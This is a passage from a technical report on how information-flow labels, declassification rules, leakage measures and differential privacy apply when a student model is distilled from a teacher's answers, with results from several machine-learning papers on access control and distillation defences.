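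Passing labels from teacher to student gives some harmless students strict labels. A student trained on a guarded teacher's menu translations gets the same label as one trained on its flaw reports. The label is an upper limit on what a student may have learned from its teacher, so a student with the guarded label may still have learned nothing worth guarding. If the labels are complete, any student without that label contains nothing that depends on a guarded source.

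The join can also be too lenient. Denning describes a database that controls access to names, to salaries, and separately to pairs of names and salaries, because the pairs can be more sensitive than either list. Goguen and Meseguer say their approach does not cover what they call the aggregation problem, in which people infer unauthorised information from authorised information. Distillation is a large-scale case of this problem. A provider may be right to label each of 2 million answers harmless, and the join of those labels is then harmless too, but the answers together may train a model that the provider would never have released. To prevent that, somebody has to give the whole collection a stricter label than any single answer has.

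### Trust works the other way round

The labels so far have tracked confidentiality, or who may learn something, but labels can also track integrity, or how far information can be relied on. Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, reverses Bell and LaPadula's rules so that unreliable information cannot flow into places that need reliable information. When inputs are combined, the result is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy input. If automatic tests have checked 1.9 million answers and nobody has checked the other 100,000, the combined dataset counts as unchecked.

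In general, a student inherits a prohibition if any of its inputs has it, but inherits an approval only if every input has it. For example, if a bank bans models of unknown origin from its network, the ban covers a student with any input of unknown origin, even if the bank has approved the teacher. A student trained on both a restricted teacher's answers and unchecked web text is therefore subject to the teacher's sharing restrictions and is no more trustworthy than the web text.

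### Label creep

Under the plain rule, labels only get stricter. Some early systems applied this rule very broadly. ADEPT-50, which Denning reviews, gave a running job the join of the labels of every file it had opened, whether or not the job used the contents.

The effect is worse when models train on other models' outputs, because the last model in a chain of distillations carries the restrictions of all the others. Web text spreads labels even further. Suppose a developer collects text from 1,000 websites, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing an answer from some restricted teacher. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Almost every model trained on such a collection would need that teacher's label, and the same goes for every other teacher whose answers are equally common online.

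Once label creep has given nearly every model nearly every label, the labels no longer distinguish between a student trained on 2 billion tokens of a guarded teacher's output and a model that happened to take in one forum post. Staff must then either stop obviously harmless work or ignore the labels, and they will mostly ignore them.

One solution is to lower labels deliberately or pass on only some of them, which requires judging each case. Another is to build models that keep restricted information in separate parts, so that the join covers only the parts in use.

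### What researchers have built for machine learning

*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) treats training as an information-flow problem. Each document's label is the set of people allowed to read it. Joining these labels means keeping only the people who appear in every set, so if Alice and Bob may read one document and Alice and Charlie another, only Alice may see something computed from both.

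Their version of noninterference allows for randomness in training and in a model's answers. It requires that documents off-limits to any member of the group asking a question don't change the probability of any answer. Let D be the full collection of documents and U the group of users. If D and another collection D′ have the same set of documents that everyone in U may read, then every possible answer must be equally likely with D and D′.

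A single model trained on the whole collection fails this test. Only people cleared for every document can safely use it, and opening it to anyone else declassifies the documents. The developer can pass the test by training a separate model for each group of users on the documents that group may read. The developer can also pass it by training one model on public data only and having the system look up documents the user may read when a question comes in, a method known as retrieval.

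Wutschitz and colleagues compared the options using GPT-3, with published articles as the documents and their authors as the users. Each model saw the first tenth of an abstract and had to predict the rest. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On 50 abstracts from each of two collections, the results were:

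| Model | Noninterference | Journal articles | Recent preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | yes | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| One model trained on all articles | no | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Separate model for each group of authors | yes | 8.50 | 10.6 |
| Public model with retrieval | yes | 8.42 | 8.45 |

The options that respected permissions also predicted best. However, the test favored them, because the permitted documents included the body of the article whose abstract the model was predicting. With that article excluded, retrieval still beat the public model on a much larger set of abstracts, scoring 9.71 versus 10.9 on journal articles and 10.6 versus 12.6 on preprints (lower is better).

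Retrieval has limits, though. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, expect training to remain the better way to learn from large amounts of data, or to change how a model writes. But one model for every possible set of permissions soon becomes impossible: 50 separately controlled collections can be combined in 2⁵⁰ ways, about a million billion. Their design needs only 50 small modules:

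1. The developer starts with a model trained on public data and freezes its weights.
2. For each collection, which they call a security domain, the developer trains a small set of extra layers on that domain's data alone. These layers are the domain's expert.
3. When a user sends a query, the system looks only at the experts that the user has permission to use and picks the most relevant ones, normally three.
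4. The system averages their predictions, giving more weight to the experts that have best predicted the text so far.

An ordinary design would leak information at the third step. Many language models contain experts, but they learn which expert to use from all the training data. Even if such a model used only permitted experts, its choice among them could reveal something about forbidden data, which is an implicit flow. Tiwari and colleagues therefore make the choice using only information from permitted domains. They enforce a definition close to that of Wutschitz and colleagues. If two training sets agree on every domain a user may access, models trained on them must give that user exactly the same output probabilities for every query.

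They tested the design with GPT-2 on 50 Reddit forums and with another small model, OPT, on 79 code repositories, treating each forum or repository as a separate domain. The percentages are reductions in perplexity compared with the public model:

| | Reddit forums | Code repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, user may access every domain | 38% | 44–62%, depending on the programming language |
| Ordinary training on all the data, no access control | 48% | about 75% |

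So access control preserved most of the benefit of the restricted data, but not all of it. A user with access to a single forum still got an 11.5% reduction on average. Responses took at most 1.9% longer, and each processor needed up to 13% more memory. These time and memory figures slightly understate the overhead, because they depend on three processors running the three experts in parallel. Merging the experts into one before running them avoids the need for three processors, but it reduced the gain on the forums from 38% to 29%.

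Both papers control how information flows from training data to a model's answers, using models that are now old and mostly small. Neither paper involves a teacher and a student, and neither group tested its methods on distillation, but the logic applies there in two useful ways.

The first concerns the teacher. Suppose its developer keeps a client's confidential code in one expert and switches that expert off while generating answers for a student. The answers then don't depend on the client's code, and neither does the student, as long as the prompts, filters and base don't depend on it either. Nobody has to lower a label, because no information from the code reached the student. This works only for restrictions that come from a particular set of data. The guarded and export labels in the running example apply to the teacher as a whole, so they would stay.

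A developer can also keep what the student learns from the teacher separate by freezing the published 32-billion-parameter base and training only added layers. With those layers switched off, the model is identical to the published base, and its only restriction is the base licence. This may not reduce quality much. On the five largest Reddit forums, added layers of 14 million parameters did almost as well as retraining all 117 million parameters of GPT-2. But the developer can enforce the permissions only while it runs the model and controls the switch. Anyone who obtains the file containing the added layers can turn them on, so that file needs the student's full label.

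## Deciding when a label may be lowered

Under the join rule, labels only get stricter, so a system that always followed it could never publish anything computed from a secret. Real systems have to publish some of these results. A login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals a little about the right one, and an employer may need to publish the average of salaries it keeps confidential. Such exceptions require declassification, in which someone with authority lowers the label on a particular result. The difficulty is stopping people from using the exception to get at other confidential data.

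### Four questions about a release

By 2009 researchers had proposed many definitions of a safe release. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, sort them by the question that each one answers:

- **What does the release reveal?** A policy might let outsiders learn whether a secret number is odd or even. A program obeys it if any two odd secrets, such as 3 and 7, produce the same visible output, and so do any two even ones. Noninterference is the extreme case, in which all secrets must produce the same output.
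- **Who controls it?** Some labels name an owner, and only the owner may relax them.
- **Where can it happen?** A system may let secrets out only through a reviewer. Information can then flow from secret to reviewer and from reviewer to public, but not straight from secret to public. This deliberately breaks the transitivity that Denning's order requires.
- **When can it happen?** A seller might release a software key only after payment.

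A policy that answers only one of these questions can fail. In one of Sabelfeld and Sands's examples, a shop may reveal up to four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The policy limits what the shop reveals but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker who requests four new digits each time has all sixteen after four purchases.

### Keeping outsiders from steering the release

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced a condition called robust declassification that closes this gap. An attacker may see what a system releases but must not be able to influence what it releases or whether it releases anything. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) illustrates this with a program that copies a secret z to a public place if a switch x is on. An attacker who can flip x controls whether the program releases the secret, and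 one who can overwrite z with another secret controls which secret it releases. The release is robust if the attacker can do neither.

The formal definition compares four runs. Take any two possible secrets, s₁ and s₂, and any two things the attacker might do, a and a′. The condition, leaving aside runs that never finish, is:

if output(s₁, a) = output(s₂, a), then output(s₁, a′) = output(s₂, a′)

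Robustness requires that if one course of action fails to tell the two secrets apart, every other course of action fails too. An analyst then only has to work out what a passive onlooker would learn, because interfering gains the attacker nothing. The onlooker may still learn too much. A program that publishes every secret it holds is perfectly robust, because no outsider influences what it releases.

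The condition is also too strict for many useful systems. A shop that sells information lets the buyer choose the item, and in the game Battleship a player must reveal whether the square the opponent picked contains a ship. Myers and colleagues therefore define a weaker version, qualified robustness. The programmer endorses particular untrusted inputs, accepting them whatever their values, and an attacker's influence through those inputs no longer violates the condition. In Battleship the programmer endorses the opponent's choice of square, so the opponent can ask about any square but should have no other way to extract information.

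These definitions were a poor fit for online services, whose servers normally never terminate. Askarov and Myers point out that earlier versions automatically passed any program that never terminates, even if it leaked secrets while running. They look instead at how far an attacker can influence what he learns.

### One answer and two million answers

All these researchers were writing about ordinary programs. Applying their ideas to a public model interface is this report's own reasoning.

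For a single answer in variant B, the four questions are easy. The release is the text of one answer. The provider decides to sell it, and the customer writes the prompt. The text reaches the customer only through the interface, after it has passed the provider's filters and the customer has accepted the terms.

This release is not robust, because the customer's choice of prompt affects what information comes out. If two teachers differ only in how well they find flaws in software, a customer who asks for menu translations can't tell them apart, but one who asks for flaws in a program can. Qualified robustness is a better description, because the provider in effect endorses every prompt that its filters let through, much as the Battleship program endorses every square.

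But endorsing each choice does not limit how much is revealed in total. A player with unlimited turns would know all of a 10-by-10 board after 100 shots. The board stays secret for a while only because the players take turns and the game ends. In variant B, the outsider's queries correspond to shots, and the outsider makes 2 million of them, with about 1,000 tokens in each answer.

As with the aggregation problem, permission to release each answer need not amount to permission to release the whole collection. Sabelfeld and Sands mention a policy that allows the release of either a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message, or the message encrypted with it, but never both. Either one alone is useless to an outsider, but together they reveal the message. A function that only checks whether a guess equals the secret can also eventually reveal it. A wrong guess at a four-digit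 PIN rules out just one of 10,000 possibilities, but 9,999 different guesses are always enough to find the PIN.

There is still a decent case that the provider has released the collection. It sells answers in bulk, sets the quotas, and knows that customers keep what they buy. If it lets one account buy 2 million answers, it is odd to say that it authorised each answer but not the collection. Delimited release, a definition that Sabelfeld and Sands review, supports this view. The programmer lists the expressions that may become public, and the policy permits whatever anyone can work out from the whole list. A provider whose list amounts to "the answer to any prompt" has released everything the interface can reveal. If the provider had not released the collection, it would also be awkward for honest customers, because their growing collection of harmless text would become restricted at some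 point without any indication.

On the other hand, a provider's filters may judge answers one at a time, in which case nobody has considered what a model could learn from all of them together. A quota for each account does little to limit collection if people pool accounts. The customer also picks the prompts, so the collection isn't a fair sample of what the teacher does, and may concentrate on the skill the provider most wants to keep to itself. Finally, many providers' contracts forbid using the answers to train competing models.

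Whether the *guarded* label should come off the text depends on what the provider authorised. If it knowingly sold one customer answers on this scale, it has given up secrecy over the collection as well as over each answer, and the label should be removed. If it approved answers only individually, or the buyer hid the scale by splitting the purchase among many accounts, nobody has authorised the release of the collection, even though each answer was approved. In both cases, the contract still determines what the customer may do with the text, even where the provider has given up secrecy.

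The provider can lower only its own restrictions. In an ownership scheme by Myers and Liskov that Sabelfeld and Sands describe, a release is safe if the owner named in the label makes it. The provider owns *guarded*, but not a government's export rule or the terms of the model that scored the answers, so it can't remove either of those by selling the text. This doesn't settle whether those rules apply to the student.

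Robustness matters in variant A, where the developer may want to take the *guarded* label off its own student. If this depends on a test of whether the student can find software flaws, the security staff should pick the test questions, because a team that wants to publish the student can influence the decision by picking them. The security staff should also record a checksum of the file they tested, because permission to release one version doesn't cover the next.

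### Passing on only the labels that mattered

Deciding every case by hand is slow. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, automate part of the work by dropping the labels of inputs that made little difference. They consider a language model that answers a question using a set of documents, each with its own label. Instead of joining all the labels, their system does the following:

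1. It generates an answer from all the documents.
2. It sets aside every document too strict for some lower label, and measures how much worse the model now predicts that same answer.
3. If the difference is small enough, it accepts the lower label and tries still lower ones.
4. It generates a new answer using only the documents that the final label allows, and returns this answer with that label.

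The test in steps 2 and 3 compares perplexities (lower is better):

perplexity(remaining documents) − perplexity(all documents) ≤ λ

λ is the loss of quality that the user will tolerate. Step 4 keeps the procedure safe even if the system misjudges a document's influence or a malicious document misleads it. The new answer may be worse, but the model wrote it without seeing the documents that the system set aside. A small implicit flow seems to remain. Those documents helped determine whether the lower label was acceptable, so anyone who sees an answer under that label learns a little about them.

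Siddiqui and colleagues built two variants. One puts the documents in the prompt, so the model has to run again for each trial. The other, a nearest-neighbour language model, makes one prediction without the documents and another by looking up similar passages in them, then takes a weighted average. Setting documents aside changes only the lookup, so this variant needs just one extra run of the model. As a baseline, they used introspection, asking the model which documents had influenced its answer.

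The hardest test used invented personal records. Each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, so there were 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) possible combinations. The prompt variant found exactly the right labels for 86% of the questions. Depending on the size of the model, the nearest-neighbour variant did so for 53% or 58%, and introspection for 2% or 13%.

The paper's best-known result, a more permissive label "in more than 85% of the cases", comes from a much smaller test. The researchers wrote 40 conversations in which an assistant searched the web, email or a calendar and got results from sources of high or low reliability, so the labels tracked trust rather than secrecy. A more permissive label than the plain join's was possible in 20 conversations. The prompt variant found it in 17 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 19 with the 70-billion, while introspection found it in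 9 and 16. The 85% figure therefore compares the prompt variant with the plain join, not with introspection, and the smaller model's rate was exactly 85%. On 647 questions about news articles where a more permissive label was possible, the rate was 57% with the smaller model and 39% with the larger.

Training makes influence much harder to trace. Checking how a document in a query affected the answer requires generating the answer again without it, but checking a document in the training data requires another training run. For the student in the running example, that run takes about 6 million times as much computing as writing a 1,000-token answer. If the document was in the base model's training data, retraining takes thousands of times as much computing as the student's run.

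It is also less clear what to compare. A query has one answer, and the system can check whether that answer stays the same, but a student can be asked anything, so a training example that made no difference to a thousand test answers may matter to the next one. Researchers can estimate influence with less compute than retraining takes, but a developer who drops a label based on an estimate loses the protection of step 4, because the student did train on the data. To regain that protection, the developer has to retrain the student on permitted data only. Even that doesn't help with the *guarded* label, since a student trained without any of the teacher's answers is no longer distilled from the teacher.

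Document labels are therefore best dealt with before training. Siddiqui and colleagues note that when someone knows the desired label in advance, the system can skip the search and give the model no documents with a stricter label. Planning to publish a student model amounts to fixing its label in advance.

### What a provider can withhold

A provider can also release less in each answer, as those that hide raw reasoning and token probabilities already do. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measured what such limits achieve, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter one as the student. He applied nine measures to the same 10,000 answers: paraphrasing at three strengths, wrong answers at three rates, two caps on length, and the removal of all worked reasoning. These are the results without any measure and for the strongest version of each, as percentages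 of problems solved:

| Measure | Student, maths | Student, code | Teacher's answers as customers get them, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | about 72 |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | about 60 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | about 68 |
| Worked reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Only removing the reasoning substantially weakened the student's mathematics, but it also ruined the service for customers who wanted mathematics. Nothing protected code, perhaps because a working program already contains the reasoning. Giving wrong answers lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but it meant lying to customers. Jiang concludes that whatever is useful to customers is also useful for distillation.

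The bottom row needs caution because deleting the working shouldn't make a correct final answer wrong. The fall from 78.4% to 12.6% suggests that the deletion often destroyed the answer too. If so, the student trained on damaged answers, and the experiment overstates both the protection and the loss of accuracy that would come from hiding the reasoning but leaving the answer intact. The main results also leave out the student's scores before distillation, so they don't show how much there was to protect. Jiang stresses that he tested only one pair of models, both from the same family, and only the simplest kind of distiller, who trains on every answer without changing it.

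That last limitation affects most of this research. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested leading defences on two sets of mathematics problems, against students whose training adapted to the defended answers. Those students scored roughly 50% higher, in relative terms, than the passive students in the usual tests. Even passive students gained some ability from the reasoning summaries that commercial models provide. Libon and colleagues found that one defence could cut a student's accuracy by about 40% or by only a few percent, depending on a single assumption about the distiller. They want anyone who claims protection to state how many queries the distiller can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the interface exposes.

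They also warn that regulators and lawyers may come to rely on defences that nobody has tested against a capable opponent. Someone deciding on a label could make the same mistake. If a student's maker had access only to a defended interface, that is weak evidence that the student failed to learn what the provider was protecting.

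## Working out what loss and randomness change

Lowering a label takes work, and a developer may try to avoid it by arguing that the student is a new model and should not carry the teacher's label at all. The developer's reasons would be that distillation loses most of the teacher and depends on chance at every step.

### The case for a clean break

The argument is stronger than it first sounds. In variant B, the outsider never sees the teacher's parameters, and none of the student's parameters corresponds to any of the teacher's. The outsider gets only text, and the student retains only some of it. Distillation also took a tiny share of the computing used to produce the student.

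The teacher also picks its words at random, so the same prompts would produce different answers on another run, and shuffling the examples would produce a different student from the same answers. Nobody can trace a number in the student to a particular part of the teacher. Similarly, a cook who eats in a restaurant every night for a year learns a lot but doesn't take the recipe book, and the restaurant has no say over the cook's own menu.

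All of this is true of the student in variant B. Whether this frees the student from the teacher's restrictions depends on what the loss removes and how randomness changes the rest.

### What the loss rules out

Information theory has a theorem for processes like this, the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the theorem for a source, the data it produces, and anything that somebody computes from those data, with or without randomness. For distillation it reads:

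I(teacher; student) ≤ I(teacher; answers)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to model training. They treat the randomness in a training run as a separate input, and the limit stays the same as long as that input is independent of the source. Training can therefore lose information about the teacher but can't add any. If the answers contain no information about one of the teacher's secrets, neither does the student, however its maker trains it. This holds only if information about the teacher reaches the student solely through the answers. If the teacher also grades the student's work, the grades belong on the right-hand side too.

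The inequality sets no lower limit, and a student could in principle keep everything in the answers. How much the answers can hold is a question for quantitative information flow, a branch of security research that measures the leaks that noninterference forbids. One of its measures, min-entropy leakage, compares an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try before and after seeing a system's output:

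leakage = log₂(chance afterwards / chance before)

Ten bits of leakage make a correct guess about 1,000 times as likely. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, gives the formula for the worst case, whatever the attacker believed beforehand:

capacity = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x)

Here x runs over the possible secrets and y over the possible outputs. No probability exceeds 1, so the sum can't exceed the number of possible outputs. Mestel also proves that attackers who choose their own inputs do no better by choosing among plans at random than by following the best single plan. The limit therefore covers an outsider who writes each prompt based on earlier answers.

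In the running example, each token is one of 100,000 possibilities, so it can carry at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits:

- The answers hold at most 2×10⁹ × 16.6 ≈ 3.3×10¹⁰ bits.
- The teacher's weights take up 10¹² × 8 = 8×10¹² bits.

The ceiling is about 0.4% of the size of the weights file. The outsider would need about 480 billion tokens, 240 times as many, for the ceiling to equal the size of the file.

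This rules out a copy unless the weights compress to 1/240 of their size. No published method compresses trained weights nearly that far. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gets close to one bit per parameter for language models trained with the usual balance of size and data. At that rate the teacher would still need 10¹² bits, 30 times the ceiling, and the result would be a model that performs about as well, not the original weights.

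The developer in variant A can't use this argument. The full probabilities would take up 400 times as much space as the weights, so the ceiling rules nothing out. Even the shortened lists would take up 60% as much space as the weights. The student in variant A is still a different file from the teacher, but not because too little information passed between them.

### Why a few bits can carry a lot

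The 0.4% measures only quantity, but the things that restrictions protect vary widely in value. Two billion tokens could hold 500,000 documents of 4,000 tokens each, and any one of them might contain the instructions that a restriction exists to contain. Averages can mislead badly here. Mestel discusses a system that reveals an entire secret one time in eight. Measured by mutual information, the system looks fairly safe because seven eighths of the uncertainty remains on average, but an attacker trying to get a cryptographic key would succeed one time in eight.

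Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) accordingly hold, in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, that no single measure of leakage suits every case. They have the analyst choose a gain function, which states how much each possible guess is worth to the attacker given the real secret. A guess might be useful if it gets part of the secret right or comes close to it. Mestel cites a theorem that the worst-case leakage for any gain function with values between 0 and 1 is no greater than the min-entropy capacity. So the ceiling of 3.3×10¹⁰ bits applies to useful gains, including how well a student matches the teacher on a test.

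The theorem doesn't limit how closely an outsider's student can match the teacher. Leakage is the logarithm of a ratio, here the score with the teacher's answers divided by the score without them. If the student's maker could match the teacher on 20% of the test without seeing any answers, a perfect match would be five times better, and log₂(5) is 2.3 bits. The theorem therefore can't rule out a perfect score once the channel's capacity reaches 2.4 bits, and the outsider's channel has more than ten billion times that capacity.

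Qiu and colleagues worked out how few bits a student can need from a teacher. Their method imagines a sender who has both models and a receiver who has only the student:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate texts from a random seed that both sides know, so both can produce the same series.
2. The sender uses the teacher to accept one candidate, by a rule that makes the accepted text as random as one the teacher wrote itself.
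3. The sender transmits only the candidate's number. Both sides train their copy of the student on that text, and the cycle repeats.

If the two models agree, the first candidate will do and its number takes almost no bits to send. In general it takes roughly KL(teacher ‖ student) bits, so the length depends on how much the models disagree. For students with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens, the total came to less than 4 bits per parameter, or under 0.2 bits per token. The same rate in the running example would give 50 megabytes, 0.005% of the size of the teacher's weights. This is only a rough guide, because the teacher in that experiment trained alongside the student and stayed close to it, and a fixed, much stronger teacher would disagree with its student more often. Still, the students started from random weights and learned to model English from this little information,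 so a small number of bits is poor evidence that the teacher passed on little ability.

Counting bits also ignores how much computation a result takes. A number determines its prime factors, so telling somebody the factors of a large published number conveys no information in the classical sense, though it may save years of work. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by learning only from games against itself. By classical measures, the trained model contains hardly any information beyond the rules and the learning method, which fit into a short description. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

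If everything that went into the teacher were public, somebody with unlimited computing power could rebuild it and would learn nothing new from its answers. The outsider in variant B, who used a millionth of the teacher's training operations for the distillation, could still get skills from those answers that would have taken too much computation to develop independently. When a restriction exists because of what a model can do, a large part of its purpose is to keep others from skipping that computation.

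Individual items can also survive heavy overall loss. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, look at Llama 3 70B, whose training text needs at least 2.6×10¹⁴ bits and whose weights take up 1.1×10¹² bits. (Their printed totals are a million times too large, but the ratio of about 230 to 1 is right.) They gave the model the opening of Noam Chomsky's deliberately meaningless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It assigned each of the last three words a probability above 0.9, which makes sense only if it had memorised the sentence. The quotation is famous and must appear many times in the training text, so the test is weak evidence about text that appears once.

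Franceschelli and colleagues also argue that, under copyright law, a model's weights may be a copy of the training works or, more likely, a derivative work, and that a further model trained on AI-generated text is one step further removed from those works but still derived from them. This is a legal theory, not settled law, but it rests on the sound premise that losing most of the original data does not in itself make something a new work. A compressed photograph also loses most of its original data and is still considered the same picture.

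### Chance and repeated samples

Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference compares what an observer sees with and without the secret commands. If a system behaves randomly, two runs can differ even when no secret has changed, so the definition needs adjusting. Volpano and Smith (1999), in *Probabilistic noninterference in a concurrent language*, show that it isn't enough to require that the same outputs remain possible whatever the secret is. In their example, two parts of a program run side by side, and each writes a different value into a public variable. A secret bit makes one part take longer. Either part might finish last, so both final values are always possible. But if the computer tosses a coin at each step to decide which part runs next, the slower part usually finishes last, and the public variable usually ends up equal to the secret.

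Volpano and Smith's probabilistic noninterference closes this gap by requiring that secret inputs affect neither which public results are possible nor how probable each one is. For distillation, this means comparing the distribution of students that different random seeds would produce from one teacher with the distribution from another. Two students of the same teacher may differ a good deal even though both depend on that teacher.

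A small example shows how much the probabilities matter. Suppose the teacher has a one-bit secret and answers "yes" to a certain kind of question with probability 0.55 if the bit is 1 and 0.45 if it is 0, so neither answer rules out either value. Someone who guesses the bit from one answer will be right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and will have learned 0.007 bits by Shannon's measure.

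The majority of 1,000 independent answers gives the correct bit with less than a 0.1% chance of error. If the bit is 1, the expected number of "yes" answers is 550, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the count would have to fall more than three standard deviations below that to produce a misleading majority. A smaller bias requires more answers. With probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, the same accuracy would take about 100,000 answers, and the outsider in variant B has 2 million.

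Training averages over the teacher's samples, so no separate vote is needed. Li and colleagues point out that unbiased noise tends to cancel out over many updates, while a consistent bias builds up. Random sampling therefore hides what the teacher does once but still reveals what it does regularly, including its skills.

Output that looks random can contain a hidden message. *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, by O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, describes a program that picks an unpredictable bit, shows it to a cleared user, asks that user for a bit, and publishes 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. An outsider can't work out what the user typed, but the user can send a 0 by typing the bit on the screen and a 1 by typing the opposite. The published bits are then exactly the user's message. Watermarks use a related technique.

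### Noise that does give a guarantee

Noise can protect something if the developer measures it against the thing to be protected. The standard method is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a result. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in a single record. A random procedure M has ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of results S,

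P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, which is probabilistic noninterference for that record. At ε = 0.1 it can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, at ε = 1 by about 2.7, and at ε = 10 by about 22,000. A common variant also allows a tiny probability, δ, that the limit fails.

Ordinary sampling offers no useful limit of this kind. If a teacher has memorised a ten-digit phone number from one record and repeats it 90% of the time when asked, but without that record would produce it by chance one time in 10¹⁰, then ε is at least about 23.

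PATE, short for private aggregation of teacher ensembles, builds the guarantee into distillation itself. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for classifiers:

1. The developer splits the sensitive records into separate parts, say 250, and trains one teacher on each.
2. For each public, unlabelled example, every teacher votes for a class. The developer adds random noise to each total and reveals only the winner.
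3. A student trains on the public examples with these winning labels. The developer releases the student and keeps the teachers private.

One record affects only one teacher, so it can move at most one vote from one class to another. If the noise on each total follows a Laplace distribution (the usual choice) with a typical size, or scale, of 20, each label adds ε = 2/20 = 0.1 to the privacy loss. When the vote is 200 to 50, this noise changes the winner about 0.1% of the time. The student gets nearly clean labels, and nobody can tell from them with any confidence whether a given record was in the teachers' training data.

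However, the privacy losses add up. By simple addition, the total ε could reach 100 for 1,000 labels and 200 million for 2 billion tokens at the same rate. Tighter accounting reduces the totals considerably when the teachers agree, but a PATE developer still has to limit the number of labels. If the teacher's one-bit secret were a record, each answer would satisfy ε = ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.2, which sounds strict, but 1,000 answers would still reveal the bit.

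A developer can also train a single teacher with differential privacy, by limiting each example's effect on every update and adding noise. Anything that others then compute from the teacher has the same guarantee, as long as they don't use the training records again. This is one of the few protections that a student inherits automatically, but it weakens as ε grows. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a face classifier this way with values of ε from 3.25 million to 115 million, and they acknowledge that the formal guarantee has no practical meaning at these values.

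Even a strict guarantee protects individual records, not skills. If 10,000 records teach a model to find flaws in software, removing one changes almost nothing, so the student can still learn the skill. This is intended, since a student that couldn't learn skills would be useless. For a group of 10,000 records, the limit becomes e^(10,000ε), which is too large to be a useful limit. The protection therefore depends on what the developer counts as a record. A developer who wants to protect a client's whole codebase has to treat all of it as one record and accept the extra noise.

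Jin and colleagues found the same limit when they added noise to queries. Their method classifies many slightly altered copies of each input and returns the majority verdict, so small changes to the input don't affect the reply. They tested it against an attack that reconstructs faces typical of the training data, and the strongest setting cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 4%. When they tested it against distillation of a small image classifier, more noise lowered the accuracy of both the student and the teacher, so at least part of the protection came from making the teacher worse.

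### Training runs that nobody can repeat

Randomness also makes it harder to prove where a model came from. An auditor who repeats the training and compares checksums will usually fail to get a match, even if the lineage record is accurate. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, in 16-bit arithmetic, 2048 + 1 + 1 comes to 2048 when added from left to right, but 2050 when the two ones are added first. Processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences grow over a long training run. The teacher model's answers are even harder to reproduce, especially once its provider has withdrawn the model.

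If rerunning the training fails to reproduce the student, the proof of lineage is weaker, but information has still passed from teacher to student. In the data-processing inequality, the randomness of training is just another input, and being unable to recover it later doesn't change what the other inputs contributed.

A developer can easily preserve much of the proof that would otherwise be lost by storing the answers. Their randomness then no longer matters, because the text is fixed. An auditor can train comparison models with and without the stored answers, as Chen and Du did, and in the running example those runs would be inexpensive. If the developer kept neither the answers nor the seeds, the lineage is harder to prove, but that is no reason to presume there was none.

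### Which restrictions the argument reaches

The clean-break argument works best against rules about holding or sending the teacher's weights, because the outsider in variant B does not have them, as the bit count proves. But if a rule also covers models made from the teacher's outputs, the amount of loss doesn't matter, because such a rule depends on how the student was made.

Query rules and contracts also still apply in full, because they concern what the distiller did. A customer who agreed not to train a competing model and then trained one is no less in breach if the student retained little from the teacher.

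Restrictions that come from particular data are an intermediate case. Calibrated noise can justify lowering a label on individual records if the developer can state the privacy parameter ε and what counted as a record. Neither ordinary sampling nor low average leakage can justify this.

Loss of information about refusals is a disadvantage for the student's maker. If none of the outsider's 2 million coding questions made the teacher refuse, the answers contain little information about when it would refuse, and training on them can't supply the missing information.

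In variant A, the loss gives the developer a good reason to test the student, but no reason to remove the *guarded* label before the test.

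## Testing what the student took from the teacher

A student may have picked up records from the teacher's training data, some of the teacher's skills, or habits never mentioned in the training text. Each needs its own test and its own baseline.

### Records from the teacher's training data

The usual test is membership inference, in which the tester tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in the training data. Developers have often proposed distillation as a privacy measure, because the student never sees the teacher's records. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, checked this with a strong membership test that has four steps:

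1. The tester trains many stand-in teachers on data like the real teacher's, and includes the record in question for half of them.
2. The tester distils a student from each stand-in teacher.
3. The tester notes the score that each student gives to the record's correct class, then fits one bell curve to the scores from the half with the record and another to the rest.
4. The tester gets the real student's score and compares how likely it is under each curve.

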